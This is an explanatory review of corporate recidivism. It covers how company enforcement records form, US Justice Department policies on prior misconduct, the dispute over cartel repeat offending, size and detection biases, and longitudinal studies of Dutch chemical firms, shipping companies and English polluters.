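# Corporate repeat offending and whether a company's past misconduct predicts its future compliance

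## What a company's record is and what it means for it to predict

Corporate recidivism is a company breaking the law again after authorities have established or settled an earlier violation. Criminologists have studied it since at least 1949, when Edwin Sutherland published a history of offences by 70 American corporations. The literature is still fairly small. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) found 33 studies with five or more years of data on company violations.

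Interest in the subject is mostly practical. Regulators have to decide which firms to inspect, courts have to decide how harshly to punish, and anyone who lets a company run something dangerous, such as an oil rig or an advanced AI system, would like to know whether its past conduct helps predict its future conduct. American prosecutors already assume that it does. The US Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations* tells them to consider a company's history of misconduct when deciding whether to charge it, because that history may reflect a culture that encouraged or at least condoned the misconduct. Under a department-wide policy of March 2026, a company can avoid prosecution if it reports its own crime, cooperates and puts things right, but past violations may count against it (The Washington Times, 2026).

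Whether that assumption holds depends on what goes into a record and on what "predict" means. Neither is obvious.

### How a violation gets onto the record

A company's record consists of the violations that authorities have detected and acted on. An offence enters the record only if someone notices it, an agency or prosecutor thinks it worth pursuing, and the case ends in a penalty, a settlement or a conviction. Most offences probably don't meet all three conditions.

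Many offences never enter a company's record because nobody outside the company learns of them. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They based this on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, when its former clients came under extra scrutiny that made frauds already under way more likely to surface. The share that comes to light may be even lower, because their method gives a lower bound on the share that stays hidden.

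Companies' own files suggest a much wider gap. In *The frequency of corporate misconduct*, Soltes (2019) examined confidential records from several large multinationals and found that each firm had substantiated, on average, more than two cases of misconduct per week. Public enforcement data would suggest about one case per major company every four years and four months, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. That is roughly 450 internal cases for each public one. The comparison is loose, because a firm can substantiate misconduct by an employee that no authority would treat as a violation by the company. But such cases would have to make up nearly all of the internal total to close the gap.

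Publicity doesn't guarantee a case either. In a preliminary draft, *Which Corporate Victims Get Justice?*, Admati and Buchak (2022) matched newspaper reports of harm by US companies to any legal action that followed. Some legal consequence followed 55% of the reported harms, but 90% of those against shareholders. So a company that misleads its investors will tend to build a longer record than one that injures its customers just as often.

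Very few of the recorded penalties against companies are criminal. Admati and Buchak used Violation Tracker, a database that the research group Good Jobs First compiles from more than 400 American regulatory agencies. Of the more than 512,000 penalties in it, 1,897 were criminal, or about one in 270. The database is also incomplete, because Good Jobs First leaves out penalties below $5,000 and cases with no fine. It therefore usually omits cases in which the Food and Drug Administration makes a company stop selling a dangerous product.

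Politics also affects a company's record. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) reported that 55 of the corporations that benefited from cancelled or frozen federal enforcement, about a third, had ties to the Trump administration. Whether or not those ties mattered, a company whose case an agency drops ends up with a cleaner record without having behaved any better.

All this makes it hard to know the base rate, meaning the share of comparable companies that offend in a given period, whatever their past. The US government doesn't measure corporate crime rates, as Lund and Sarin (2021) point out in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that 10% of large listed US firms commit securities fraud in any year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. But for most kinds of violation, researchers have only the rate at which authorities catch companies.

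### How cases end

A case against a company typically ends in a regulatory penalty. An agency fines the company, usually to bring it back into compliance. In a consent decree or order, the company accepts certain duties without a trial, and a court or agency can enforce them if the company doesn't meet them.

Criminal cases end in more varied ways. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file a charge and drop it later if the company meets set terms. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), they agree not to pursue a charge on the same condition. The two "differ in form rather than substance," in the view of the Manhattan Institute's *Justice Out of the Shadows*. Typical terms include a fine, restitution to victims, a better compliance programme and help with investigating individuals. The agreements usually run for two or three years, according to Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate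 Crime*. Judges have little to do with these agreements. Most of the 12 judges who answered questions for *Corporate Crime* (2009), a report by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, had played little part in the DPAs they handled.

A guilty plea goes further, because the company admits the crime and is convicted. Any of these criminal settlements can also require the company to pay for a corporate monitor, an outsider who checks and reports on its compliance. The most lenient option is for prosecutors to decline to prosecute.

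The form in which a case ends depends partly on bargaining and the policy of the day, as well as on how bad the conduct was. The Department of Justice signed 38 DPAs and NPAs in fiscal year 2007, by GAO's count. It signed 14 in 2025, according to *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies in such cases. Guilty pleas made up 248 of the 331 public criminal resolutions that the firm counted from 2022 through 2025. The Department also ended several monitorships early in 2025. Under the March 2026 policy, a company that narrowly misses the conditions for a declination gets an NPA with no monitor, according to Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026).

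Older records are also harder to trace, because the Department had no central list of its own DPAs and NPAs until 2009, sixteen years after it signed the first two. GAO had to piece one together from congressional files, academic papers, websites and press releases.

### Three questions that people run together

The claim that a company's past predicts its future could mean that some companies offend repeatedly, or that a company with a record is more likely to offend than a comparable company without one. It could also mean that the earlier offence, or the punishment for it, changed the company and so caused the later offence. Each claim needs its own evidence, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

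Between 10% and 20% of significant US corporate criminal resolutions involve repeat offenders, according to Crime and Justice News' *DOJ Takes 'Carrots and Sticks' Approach to Corporate Crime*. But repeat offenders would exist even if a company's record predicted nothing. If 1,000 identical companies each had a 10% chance of a recorded violation every year, regardless of what happened the year before, about 650 would have at least one violation after ten years, and about 260 would have two or more. The records of those 260 would not help predict which companies will offend next, because all 1,000 would still have the same 10% chance the following year.

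Showing that a record raises the odds of a violation requires comparing companies that have a record with companies that don't. Suppose half of the 1,000 companies are careful, with a 2% chance of a violation each year, and half are careless, with an 18% chance. The average is still 10%. In the first year about 100 companies commit a violation, 90 of them careless and 10 careful. In the second year about 16% of those 100 commit a violation, compared with about 9% of the other 900. In this case the record does predict violations, because a company that has one is more likely to be careless.

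A first violation can predict a second without having changed the company. In the example, every firm is exactly as careless in the second year as in the first. Lasting differences that make some firms offend more than others are called persistent heterogeneity. A chemical company with nobody on staff who understands the storage rules will keep breaking them, whether or not it is fined.

The alternative is state dependence, in which the earlier offence or its punishment changes the firm's later risk of offending. For example, a company might hire a safety engineer because it was fined, and then offend less. The risk can also increase. Kluin and colleagues raise the possibility that managers who see regulation as overzealous or unfair will offend out of defiance.

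Two years of data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The figures would look much the same if all 1,000 companies had started out alike and the fines had made managers so resentful that their firms' risk rose from 10% to 16%. Separating the explanations requires more years of data on the same firms and a regression model designed to do it. An inspector who only wants to know which plants to visit doesn't need the answer, but a prosecutor choosing a penalty does, because a bigger fine is a poor remedy for defiance and won't fix a lack of expertise unless the company also spends money on gaining it.

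How much a record predicts can be stated as a relative or an absolute risk. Relative risk compares two groups. In the careful-and-careless example, companies with a record were about 1.8 times as likely to offend in the second year as companies without one. Absolute risk is the chance itself, which was 16% for companies with a record. So "nearly twice as likely to offend" and "five in six stayed clean" both fairly describe the same companies. The two measures can give even more different impressions when an event is rare. A risk that rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 has tripled and is still tiny, though if the event is a refinery explosion, preventing the increase may well be worth the money.

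### What can make a record misleading

Some companies have long records mainly because they are big. Exposure is the number of chances a company has to offend and be caught, which rises with its number of plants, products or inspections. If every plant has a 1% chance of a violation each year, a company with one plant has a 1% chance of at least one violation, and a company with 100 plants has a 63% chance, even if both run their plants equally well. The usual remedy is to count violations per plant or per inspection, or to compare firms of similar size in the same industry. The Department of Justice similarly asks prosecutors to consider whether the regulatory history of a company in a heavily regulated industry is comparable to that of its peers.

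Detection bias arises when authorities are more likely to notice some firms' offences than others'. A company's record can itself cause this bias, because inspectors who find a serious violation return to check whether the company has fixed it, and may then find something else. Kluin and colleagues warn that violations in one period are therefore sometimes not independent of violations in the next, and that the counts partly measure what the regulator does. If two plants broke the rules equally often but inspectors visited one three times as often as the other, that plant would have far more violations on file.

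Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually bad period to be followed by a more ordinary one, even if nobody reformed anything. The 100 companies that committed a violation in the first year were selected because they offended, and only about 16 of them offend the next year. If a regulator had sent all 100 on a compliance course in between, the course would appear to have worked very well even if it had no effect. A before-and-after comparison of punished firms therefore means little without a group of similar firms that nobody punished.

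The order of a company's cases also may not match the order of its misconduct. A price-fixing conspiracy can run for years before anyone discovers it, so a company may settle one case and then face a second over conduct that had already begun, or even ended, when it signed the first settlement. The second case looks like a repeat offence on the company's record, but it is very weak evidence that the settlement failed. The Department of Justice asks prosecutors to check whether the newer case concerns conduct from before, during or after the older one.

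### Why a company is an awkward thing to follow

A person with a criminal record remains the same person, but a company can change its managers, owners and most of its business while keeping its name, or change only its name.

The problem is clearest when a company changes owners. In 2002 the trucking firm Overnite Transportation, then owned by the railway company Union Pacific, paid a penalty. Union Pacific spun it off in 2003, United Parcel Service bought it in 2005, and TFI International bought it from UPS in 2021, as Mattera (2022) of Good Jobs First recounts. Violation Tracker mostly assigns penalties to the current parent, so this one now counts towards the total of TFI, which bought the business nineteen years after the penalty. Good Jobs First similarly lists a $1 million safety penalty from 2019 against the truck maker Navistar under Volkswagen. This makes some legal sense, since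 a buyer typically takes on the liabilities of what it buys. But the Overnite penalty seems close to worthless as a guide to how TFI's managers will behave. Good Jobs First has since added the owner at the time of each penalty, but only for paying subscribers.

The US Department of Justice, by contrast, tells prosecutors to give the most weight to recent US criminal cases and to misconduct that involved the same people or happened under the same management. Criminal settlements count for less if they are more than ten years older than the conduct under investigation, as do civil or regulatory settlements more than five years older. Offences by a distant affiliate with separate managers and compliance staff also count for less. Prosecutors are told to give minimal weight to what an acquired business did before the purchase, provided the buyer has brought it into a sound compliance programme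 and dealt with the causes of the misconduct. These rules imply that what carries over from one offence to the next is people and the systems they run. That is plausible, but the Department cites no data for the cut-offs.

If the theory is right, some of the risk moves with executives when they change jobs. An executive who tolerated violations at one firm can move to another with a spotless record, and neither company's record will show that the risk has moved. Kluin and colleagues note that researchers also lose whole companies from their samples over the years, as firms merge, go out of business or drop off the original list. If the worst offenders are also the most likely to fail, the companies left at the end of a long study will look better behaved than the original group.

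## Counts of repeat offenders in enforcement records

The simplest way to measure repeat offending is to count the companies that appear more than once in a list of cases. Sutherland did this in his 1949 history, using decisions by courts and regulatory agencies against 70 large American firms over about 45 years. He found 980 decisions, an average of 14 per firm. All but two of the firms (97.1%) were repeat offenders.

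Later counts are far lower. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin started from a list of 384 federal prosecutions of public companies between 2001 and 2018, including those that ended in DPAs and NPAs. They matched 372 of these cases to financial data, assigned subsidiaries to their parents, and merged cases settled within a year of each other that concerned the same misconduct. That left 348 cases against 272 parent companies, of which 51 (18.7%) had more than one case.

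In *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019), Public Citizen counted 38 companies that faced a new federal criminal case after signing a DPA or NPA. For twelve of them, the new case came before the earlier agreement expired, and for another nine it came within a year and a half afterwards. The 38 companies signed 78 of the 535 agreements made since 1992. The other 457 agreements involved at most 457 companies, so repeat offenders made up at least about 8% of the companies that signed. Public Citizen concludes that the agreements don't stop companies from reoffending, but it doesn't compare these companies with ones that pleaded guilty instead.

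The 10% to 20% figure mentioned earlier comes from a 2022 speech by Lisa Monaco, then the Justice Department's second-in-command (*Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks on Corporate Criminal Enforcement*). She didn't explain how the Department had counted repeat offenders. Her figure is a share of cases, whereas Lund and Sarin's 18.7% is a share of companies. By subtraction, their 51 repeat offenders accounted for 127 of the 348 cases, or 36%. If only second and later cases count as repeat offences, the figure is 76 cases, or 22%.

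### Why the figures differ so much

Sutherland counted civil and regulatory decisions, while the later counts include only federal criminal cases. Only about one in 270 penalties in Violation Tracker is criminal, so the later counts leave out most of a typical company's record.

Sutherland's window was also much longer. Suppose all 70 firms had been identical and had received decisions at random, at the average rate of 14 in 45 years. The chance of any one firm having fewer than two would have been about 1 in 80,000, so practically all of them would have been repeat offenders. At the same rate, only about 46% would have been repeat offenders in a five-year window. Sutherland's 97.1% is therefore no evidence that past misconduct predicts future misconduct. The two firms with fewer than two decisions suggest that the firms weren't identical, though they may have differed in size or industry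 rather than in honesty.

The window also affects trends. Lund and Sarin report that companies with an earlier case accounted for 7% of cases in 2010, 28% in 2011 and 50% in 2015. Some rise was inevitable, because their data start in 2001 and omit anything a company did before then. The 1,000 identical companies described earlier each have a 10% chance of a violation every year. In the second year of data, 10% of the offenders would have an earlier violation on file, and by the tenth year 61% would, although no company had become more likely to offend.

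Lund and Sarin reply that the jump in 2011 was too sudden to be explained by the length of the data. That seems right, but their data average only about 19 cases a year, so a few banks can change the share a lot. Barclays, JPMorgan, the Royal Bank of Scotland and UBS were all on at least their third case in 2015.

Counts like these also use the date of the case rather than the date of the misconduct, so they can make a company look as if it kept reoffending when its offenses happened at around the same time. HSBC is one of Lund and Sarin's examples. In 2012 the bank admitted helping to launder money for drug cartels, paid $1.9 billion and signed an agreement that deferred prosecution. It signed another in 2018 over fraud in the foreign exchange market, and a third in 2019 over helping American clients evade tax. The currency fraud took place in 2010 and 2011, and the tax scheme ran from 2000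 to 2010, so both came before the 2012 settlement. The three cases suggest that HSBC had serious problems in several of its businesses during the same period.

### The dispute over cartels

A long argument about cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to fix prices or divide up markets, centres on the order of offences. In *Recidivism Revealed*, Connor (2010) assembled data on 648 international cartels discovered between 1990 and 2009. He called a company a recidivist if authorities had sanctioned it for more than one cartel, no matter where or when. By this definition, 389 companies, or 18.4% of those he could identify, were recidivists. They had taken part in an average of four cartels each, and the French oil company Total in 27. Connor concluded that recidivism was rising and that penalties were too low to deter it.

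Connor's count was higher because he included companies that had belonged to several cartels at the same time and assigned each cartel to the company's current parent. Hoechst and Rhône-Poulenc, two chemical companies that had both fixed vitamin prices, merged in 1999 and later became part of Sanofi-Aventis. Connor counted both companies' cartels against Sanofi-Aventis, which came second on his list with 22 cartels.

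Three Justice Department officials, Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011), disputed his findings in *Recidivism Eliminated*, arguing that a recidivist is someone who relapses after punishment. They searched American records from July 23, 1999 onward and found no company that had joined a cartel after a conviction for an earlier one. On that date, a court first sent a foreign executive to prison in an American case against an international cartel. Four companies had more than one conviction after that date, but all four had joined their later cartels before their first conviction. The German company Degussa, for example, received sentences in 2002 and 2004 but had left both cartels by 1998.

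Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemical company, was sentenced for one cartel in July 2001 but stayed in another, which fixed the price of hydrogen peroxide, until that December. Werden and colleagues don't count this as a relapse, because Akzo had joined the second cartel in 1998. But a company that is still fixing prices four months after being punished for it hasn't obviously reformed. Akzo would count under the European Commission's definition, which includes a firm that "continues or repeats" an infringement after a finding against it (Ratner and Madiraju, *99 antitrust problems*, 2026).

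In *Serial Collusion in Context*, Levenstein, Marvão and Suslow (2015) compared the rival definitions and added two datasets of their own, one European and one American.

| Data | In more than one cartel | Joined a new cartel after investigation or indictment over another | Joined a new cartel after punishment for another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor, worldwide, 1990–2009 | 389 of 2,114 firms (18.4%) | Not counted | Not counted |
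| Levenstein and colleagues, EU, 1998–2014 | 89 of 510 (17.5%) | 10 (2.0%) | 5 (1.0%) |
| Levenstein and colleagues, US, 1961–2013 | 113 of 2,054 (5.5%) | 14 (0.7%) | Not counted |
| Werden and colleagues, US, 1999–2011 | 4 companies | Not counted | 0 |

Most of the dispute comes from how repeat offenders are defined. All three figures in the European row describe the same 510 firms, but the share counted as repeat offenders falls from 17.5% to 1% when the definition changes.

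The narrow definition, however, can miss relapses because they take a long time to appear in the records. To be counted, a company has to join a new cartel, and the authorities have to discover it and finish the case before the data end. European chemical cartels lasted nearly eight years on average. Akzo joined a calcium carbide cartel in 2004, three years after its first European fine, and the Commission fined it for this in 2009. A company that paid a fine in 2010 and started again in 2011 would probably be missing from data that stop in 2014.

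Many cartels are also never detected. Ratner and Madiraju cite research that puts the detection rate below 20% in both the United States and Europe. If authorities catch one cartel in five, the five known European relapses would represent about 25, or 5% of the firms. This estimate is rough because experienced colluders may be better at hiding or may attract more attention. Still, 5% is much closer to 1% than to Connor's 18%.

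Connor tried to look forward in time. He found that, of the 52 companies with the most cartels, all those sanctioned in the 1990s were sanctioned again in the following decade. But he had chosen the 52 because each had been in at least seven cartels over the two decades combined, which excluded any company that stopped after one or two cases in the 1990s.

Werden and colleagues credit prison sentences with eliminating recidivism. In the longer American record, however, detected relapses were already rare in the decades before foreign executives went to jail, so it is hard to give prison most of the credit. Levenstein and colleagues attribute the low numbers to consistent enforcement, and think firms relapse when enforcement lapses. Fourteen cases in half a century are too few to test either explanation well. The figures are also preliminary, and probably too low because the researchers didn't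 trace companies that had changed their names.

The argument continues in PYMNTS's *Recidivism, Multiple Offending, and Serial Offending in Antitrust* (2026), which repeats the claim that the United States appears to have had no antitrust recidivism since 1999. Morrison Foerster's *Antitrust Recidivism* (2026) offers a reason why companies nevertheless have several convictions. Enforcement policy gives a company under investigation an incentive to disclose any other conspiracies it belongs to, which often overlap in time. Ratner and Madiraju, whose law firm sues cartels for damages, think enforcement is too weak under either definition.

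The better definition depends on the purpose of the count. Researchers who want to know whether punishment worked need to count offences that a company began or continued after it was punished. If they want to know whether some companies are more prone to collude than others, simultaneous cartels are also useful evidence. Connor describes how executives at Hoffmann-La Roche, who had revived the vitamins cartel, later approached the American food processor ADM to form one in citric acid. Its success led ADM's managers to start another in lysine, an animal feed additive. A company where collusion spreads like this is presumably a worse risk than one where a single manager fixed the price of one product, even if the company is convicted of all its offences on the same day.

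### Big companies and small ones

A company must sell several products to join several cartels, and most of Connor's leading offenders were large and diversified. He points out that if rogue managers appear at random, a group with ten divisions is ten times as likely to be caught as a specialised firm with one division.

The same arithmetic applies to factories. Suppose every plant has a 2% chance of a violation each year. Over ten years, a firm with one plant has about a 1.6% chance of two or more violations, and a firm with ten plants has a 60% chance. A firm with 100 plants is almost certain to have at least two and should expect about 20, even though it runs each plant as well as the other firms do. If it halved the risk at every plant, it would still expect about ten violations and would still be more than 99.9% likely to be a repeat offender. A regulator who judged firms by their number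 of violations would rank it below the smaller firms, even though its plants were safer.

Sally Simpson and colleagues found in 2007 that firms with more facilities had higher counts of environmental violations but lower rates. An older study by Clinard and Yeager, which Connor cites, similarly found that large corporations generally committed no more violations for their size than small ones did. Large companies look much worse when counts are not adjusted for size. Connor also cites Dalton and Kesner's study of antitrust violations from 1980 to 1984, in which 24% of the 250 largest American industrial companies were repeat offenders, compared with 7.6% of the next 250.

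The criminal counts are also skewed towards large companies. Of Public Citizen's 38 companies, 36 have appeared on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. Lund and Sarin's repeat offenders were also much larger than their one-time offenders, and they suspect that big companies reoffend because their fines are too small to deter them. Repeat offenders paid an average of $256 million, equal to 0.22% of their assets, while one-time offenders paid an average of $122 million, equal to 16.84% of theirs. As a share of assets or revenue, fines were even lower for second and later offences.

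This is suggestive, but size alone could produce the same result. A very large company has many chances to offend, and almost any fine is small next to its assets. Repeat cases and relatively small fines would therefore go together even if fines had no effect on behaviour. Lund and Sarin adjust the fines, but not the number of offences, for company size. They acknowledge that large firms have more opportunities to offend and that prosecutors may prefer famous targets. They also check whether repeat offenders had simply been watched more closely after their first case, and find that these companies were no more likely than one-time offenders to have had a monitor or compliance audits imposed.

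The significance of a repeat offence depends on the company's industry as well as its size. Levenstein and colleagues counted 23 European chemical cartels, involving 106 firms, among those fined between 1998 and 2014. A record of two cartels may be fairly ordinary for a chemical company but would be unusual in an industry where collusion is rare.

### How American prosecutors weigh an old record

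The Department of Justice's *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* (2022), which Monaco announced in her speech that year, addresses some of these problems. It generally gives less weight to criminal settlements after ten years and to others after five, but repeated misconduct outside those periods can still count if it suggests that the company lacks proper safeguards.

Prosecutors also ask whether the old and new misconduct had the same root cause. A bribery case and an accounting case, for example, could both come from a finance department that never questions large payments. The memo tells prosecutors to look at what the company did about the cause, such as disciplining employees, recovering pay or replacing managers. Prosecutors also consider whether the company was on probation or under a monitor when it committed the newer offence, which helps distinguish a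 relapse from an old offence that was discovered late.

US Justice Department rules discourage but don't forbid successive deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) and non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) with the same company. A senior official must approve any such offer in writing. Boeing signed a DPA in 2021 and an NPA in 2025.

The Department of Justice later put these rules into its manual for prosecutors, with a few changes. Under a 2024 revision, a buyer that reports misconduct it discovers while acquiring a company, cooperates and fixes the problem can have the acquired company's past disregarded entirely. Under the 2022 memo, companies were to be ready to list ten years of criminal resolutions and five years of civil and regulatory ones. The manual's standard request covers only criminal resolutions and pending investigations, though prosecutors can still ask for more.

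The newer policies on companies that report their own crimes left the manual's ten-year and five-year discounts in place. The Department of Justice's March 2026 policy applies to all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. It is very similar to one that the Criminal Division issued in May 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. The policy uses the term "corporate recidivism" for a record that can count against a company. DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide corporate enforcement policy* (2026) defines this as a criminal adjudication or resolution that either occurred within the last five years or was based on similar misconduct.

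A company's record can matter at one stage of a case and not at another. A seven-year-old conviction for an unrelated crime wouldn't count as recidivism when prosecutors decide whether a company that reported itself qualifies for a declination. If the company didn't qualify for some other reason, prosecutors could still give the conviction weight in choosing a charge. A conviction for similar misconduct seems to count in the declination decision however old it is.

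None of these rules directs prosecutors to adjust a company's record for its size, and the peer comparison mentioned earlier applies only in highly regulated industries.

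## Studies that follow the same companies for years

A count of repeat offenders totals each company's violations over a period without showing when they happened. A company with 30 violations in fifteen years may have committed two every year, or all 30 in the first three years and none since. An inspector would want to treat those two companies very differently, but would need a year-by-year record of violations to tell them apart.

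For their 2026 review, Kluin and colleagues collected 33 studies with data covering several years. Of these, 27 were panel studies, which follow the same companies over time. The other six gathered cases over several years without tracking particular companies, so they can't show whether any company changed. The panels range from 19 coal companies to 4,621 firms, and only four are from outside the United States. Most cover large listed companies. Only 15 of the 27 examined changes within companies, and several researchers analysed years of data as if it all came from a single point in time.

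Estimates of how many companies offend range from about 15% to nearly all of them. Simpson, Layana and Galvin (2026), in *Patterns of corporate life-course offending*, counted cases of accounting fraud, bribery, anti-competitive behaviour and pollution that authorities had brought against 3,385 large American companies between 1996 and 2013. They found at least one alleged offence at 15.4% of the companies. Dutch inspectors found at least one violation at 93.8% of the companies that handled large amounts of hazardous chemicals between 2007 and 2021. They visited most of these companies at least every three years and recorded every violation they found. The gap between the two figures probably comes much more from how offences were found and counted than from any difference in the companies' honesty.

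In most studies of how often companies offend, a small share of companies committed a large share of the violations. Bartlett and colleagues studied 33 Australian corporate groups and found that a third of the offending groups had committed 76% of the offences. Chance alone produces a good deal of concentration, so such figures are weaker evidence of a hard core of offenders than they seem. Among the 1,000 identical companies described earlier, the 26% with two or more violations after ten years would have committed 61% of all the violations.

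Several studies in the review found that earlier violations predicted later ones, though Simpson and Schell got conflicting results from one dataset depending on whether they compared firms with each other or followed them over time. Researchers have more difficulty telling how long companies keep offending, because nearly all the data begin well after the companies were founded and end while many are still in business.

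The review has even less on the mix of offences. Most researchers studied one area of law, such as pollution or price-fixing, or counted all violations together. Only Baucus and Near, in 1991, analysed different kinds separately. They found that each kind was predicted by mostly the same characteristics, with some exceptions for antitrust. This is weak support for the idea that lawbreaking companies commit many kinds of offence rather than specialising in one.

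### How trajectory modelling sorts companies

Four studies in the review used group-based trajectory modelling, which criminologists also use to study individual offenders. It groups companies whose violations followed a similar course over the years, in both level and direction.

The data consist of a row of numbers for each company, such as its violations per inspection in 2007, 2008 and so on. The researcher picks a number of groups to start with, say three. Each group has a curve, which gives the expected number of violations in each year, and a share of the companies. A computer then adjusts the curves and shares until they make the actual rows of numbers as probable as possible. In symbols, the probability of company *i*'s row is

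P(yᵢ) = Σⱼ πⱼ × Πₜ P(yᵢₜ | λⱼₜ)

πⱼ is the share of companies in group *j*, λⱼₜ is the number of violations that group *j*'s curve predicts for year *t*, and yᵢₜ is the number company *i* had that year. The product leaves out years without an inspection because they have no data.

Researchers repeat this with two groups, four groups and so on. Adding curves nearly always improves the fit, so they compare the versions using scores that penalise each added curve, such as the Bayesian information criterion. After choosing a version, they put each company in the group whose curve best matches its row of data.

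Suppose there are two equally common groups of companies. Those in the steady group average two violations at every inspection, while those in the falling group average four at the first inspection, two at the second and one at the third. One company records four, two and one. If violations vary around the average as random counts usually do (a Poisson distribution), that record is about 2.9 times as likely to come from the falling group. The probability that the company belongs to that group is therefore about 75%, which leaves about a 25% chance that it is a steady company that had a bad first inspection. If steady companies were three times as common as falling ones, the company would be about equally likely to belong to either group.

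The model also produces groups whether or not companies really come in distinct types, though the groups can be useful even if they don't. With more companies or more years of data, the same method might well produce a different number of groups. Some companies also have too little data to show a trend. In the Dutch chemical study, 7.1% of the companies had only one inspection, so the model grouped them by their level alone.

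### Hazardous-chemical companies in the Netherlands

*Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations* (Kluin, Blokland and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of these studies. It covers 567 Dutch companies subject to the EU's Seveso Directive, which sets safety rules for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Inspectors from the safety, labour and environmental agencies visit these sites together and enter the results in a shared register. Between 2007 and 2021 they found 11,079 violations in 5,975 inspections, an average of about 20 violations per company.

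Of the 567 companies, 63 (11.11%) had more than 40 violations each, and together they committed 33.6% of the total. If all the companies had been equally likely to break the rules and had received equal attention, practically none would have passed 40 by chance.

Extra inspections explain part of this. According to the paper's text, these companies received 19.5% of the inspections, but a chart in the same paper shows 12%. The text is probably right, because the chart's inspection figures match the paper's counts of companies, which suggests that someone plotted the wrong numbers. If 19.5% is correct, inspectors found about 3.2 violations per visit at the worst companies and 1.5 at the others, or about twice as many. The chart's figure would imply nearly four times as many.

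The model that fitted best had seven groups.

| Path, 2007–2021 | Companies | Share of violations | Average violations per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, rising slightly | 105 (18.5%) | 6.0% | 0.7 |
| Low, falling | 95 (16.8%) | 6.8% | 0.8 |
| Steady | 138 (24.3%) | 24.0% | 1.7 |
| Middling, falling | 73 (12.9%) | 14.9% | 1.9 |
| High, falling from about 5 to 2 | 87 (15.3%) | 25.4% | 3.2 |
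| Highest, falling from about 9.5 to 3 | 33 (5.8%) | 12.7% | 5.0 |
| Rising from about 1 to 5.5 | 36 (6.3%) | 10.2% | 2.8 |

About half the companies were on falling paths and a quarter were on rising ones. Among the worst companies, 52 of 68 (76%) were on falling paths, seven were steady, and nine (13%) were on the steeply rising path. This breakdown covers 68 companies, apparently because it includes five with exactly 40 violations.

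This is a problem for a regulator who ranks companies by total violations. The regulator would rank all 52 improving companies as worse offenders than 27 of the 36 companies on the steeply rising path, because those 27 hadn't yet accumulated 40 violations. The rising group started with almost the fewest violations per inspection of the seven groups and had the most by 2021.

Kluin and colleagues couldn't explain why some companies improved and others got worse. Neither the type of business nor the amount of dangerous material on site differed significantly between the groups. Sites close enough to other hazardous sites for an accident to spread were less common in the low groups, but that doesn't explain why a company's record would improve or worsen. The register had no data on size, profits or management, which seem likelier causes. The researchers avoided labels such as "chronic offender"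 for the groups because a company's reasons for breaking the rules may change. An earlier study by Kluin of fifteen such companies had suggested that they stayed in the same category from 1999 to 2011, but the later study, with a larger sample and a longer period, found that some companies did change.

The study's biggest weakness is that it doesn't measure severity. As the researchers point out, an employee drinking coffee in a room with dangerous substances counts as one violation, and so does gross neglect that leads to a devastating fire. A company that went from nine trivial violations per inspection to three serious ones would still rank among those that improved most.

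### American companies, Dutch ships and English polluters

Simpson and colleagues found only three groups among their 3,385 American companies. Nearly 85% never or almost never offended, 12.5% offended occasionally throughout the period, and 2.9%, or about 98 companies, started with many offences and then fell steeply. The first group is nearly the same size as the share of companies with no recorded offence, so its low, flat curve provides little evidence about how companies behave after they offend. The occasional offenders are better evidence of persistence, since they kept offending at a low rate for years.

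*Corporate offending in Dutch inland shipping* (Meester, Kluin and colleagues, 2025) followed 4,036 companies with barges and other inland vessels from 2015 to 2020. Two thirds had at least one violation, and 9.6% of the companies committed 49.4% of all violations. Violations stayed low at most companies, stayed high at a small minority, and rose or fell at the rest.

Meester and colleagues got different results for individual ships. Some groups of ships got worse over time and others improved, but no group had a bad record throughout. A company could therefore have a persistently bad record without owning any persistently bad ship. This might mean that careless managers cause trouble on one vessel after another, or just that a company with a large fleet usually has some ship in trouble. The characteristics of ships and companies differed only slightly between the groups, so they would be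 of limited use for predicting which ones will have bad records. The researchers conclude that regulators need to keep updating their list of targets.

Hunter (2023), in *Pinpointing persistent polluters*, asked which English companies reoffended after the Environment Agency had pursued them. His data cover 2,952 companies and 4,866 violations between 2000 and 2016. Kluin and colleagues cite the study as another example of concentration because 528 companies committed half the violations, but those 528 were all the repeat offenders, about 18% of the companies. The other 2,424 companies committed the remaining 2,424 violations, so they must have had one each.

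Large companies, utilities and new companies were more likely to reoffend. Size and sector may largely reflect exposure, since a water company with hundreds of treatment works has many chances to pollute a river. New companies may reoffend more because they lack the staff and procedures to follow the rules, whereas an old company that offends for the first time has gone many years without an offence. If that is the reason, a long clean record also helps predict future compliance.

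In Hunter's study, whether a company paid a fine after its first offence didn't predict whether it would reoffend. This is weak evidence that fines don't work, because the Agency may have fined the companies that were already more likely to reoffend. If so, fines could have deterred those companies just enough to bring their reoffending rate down to everyone else's. The study also isn't a panel, so it can't show companies changing after a fine.

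A later study, *Testing the assumptions of history-dependent approaches to regulation* (Hunter, 2025), compared violators with companies that had no record. The sample included 445 companies with one violation between 2010 and 2021, 1,826 with several, and 4,500 with none. Utilities were again more likely to be repeat violators. Companies with lower net income and higher short-term debts were more likely to be violators, whether one-time or repeat, but so were companies with a higher return on equity, which financial trouble alone would not explain. Accounting figures could therefore help regulators find likely violators that have no record yet, but they seem less useful for distinguishing one-time violators from repeat violators.

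Repeat offenders made up about 18% of violators in the first English study and 80% in the second. Both studies used Environment Agency cases from overlapping periods, so they must have counted different violations or different companies. One possible reason is that the second study needed companies' financial accounts, which would favour larger firms.

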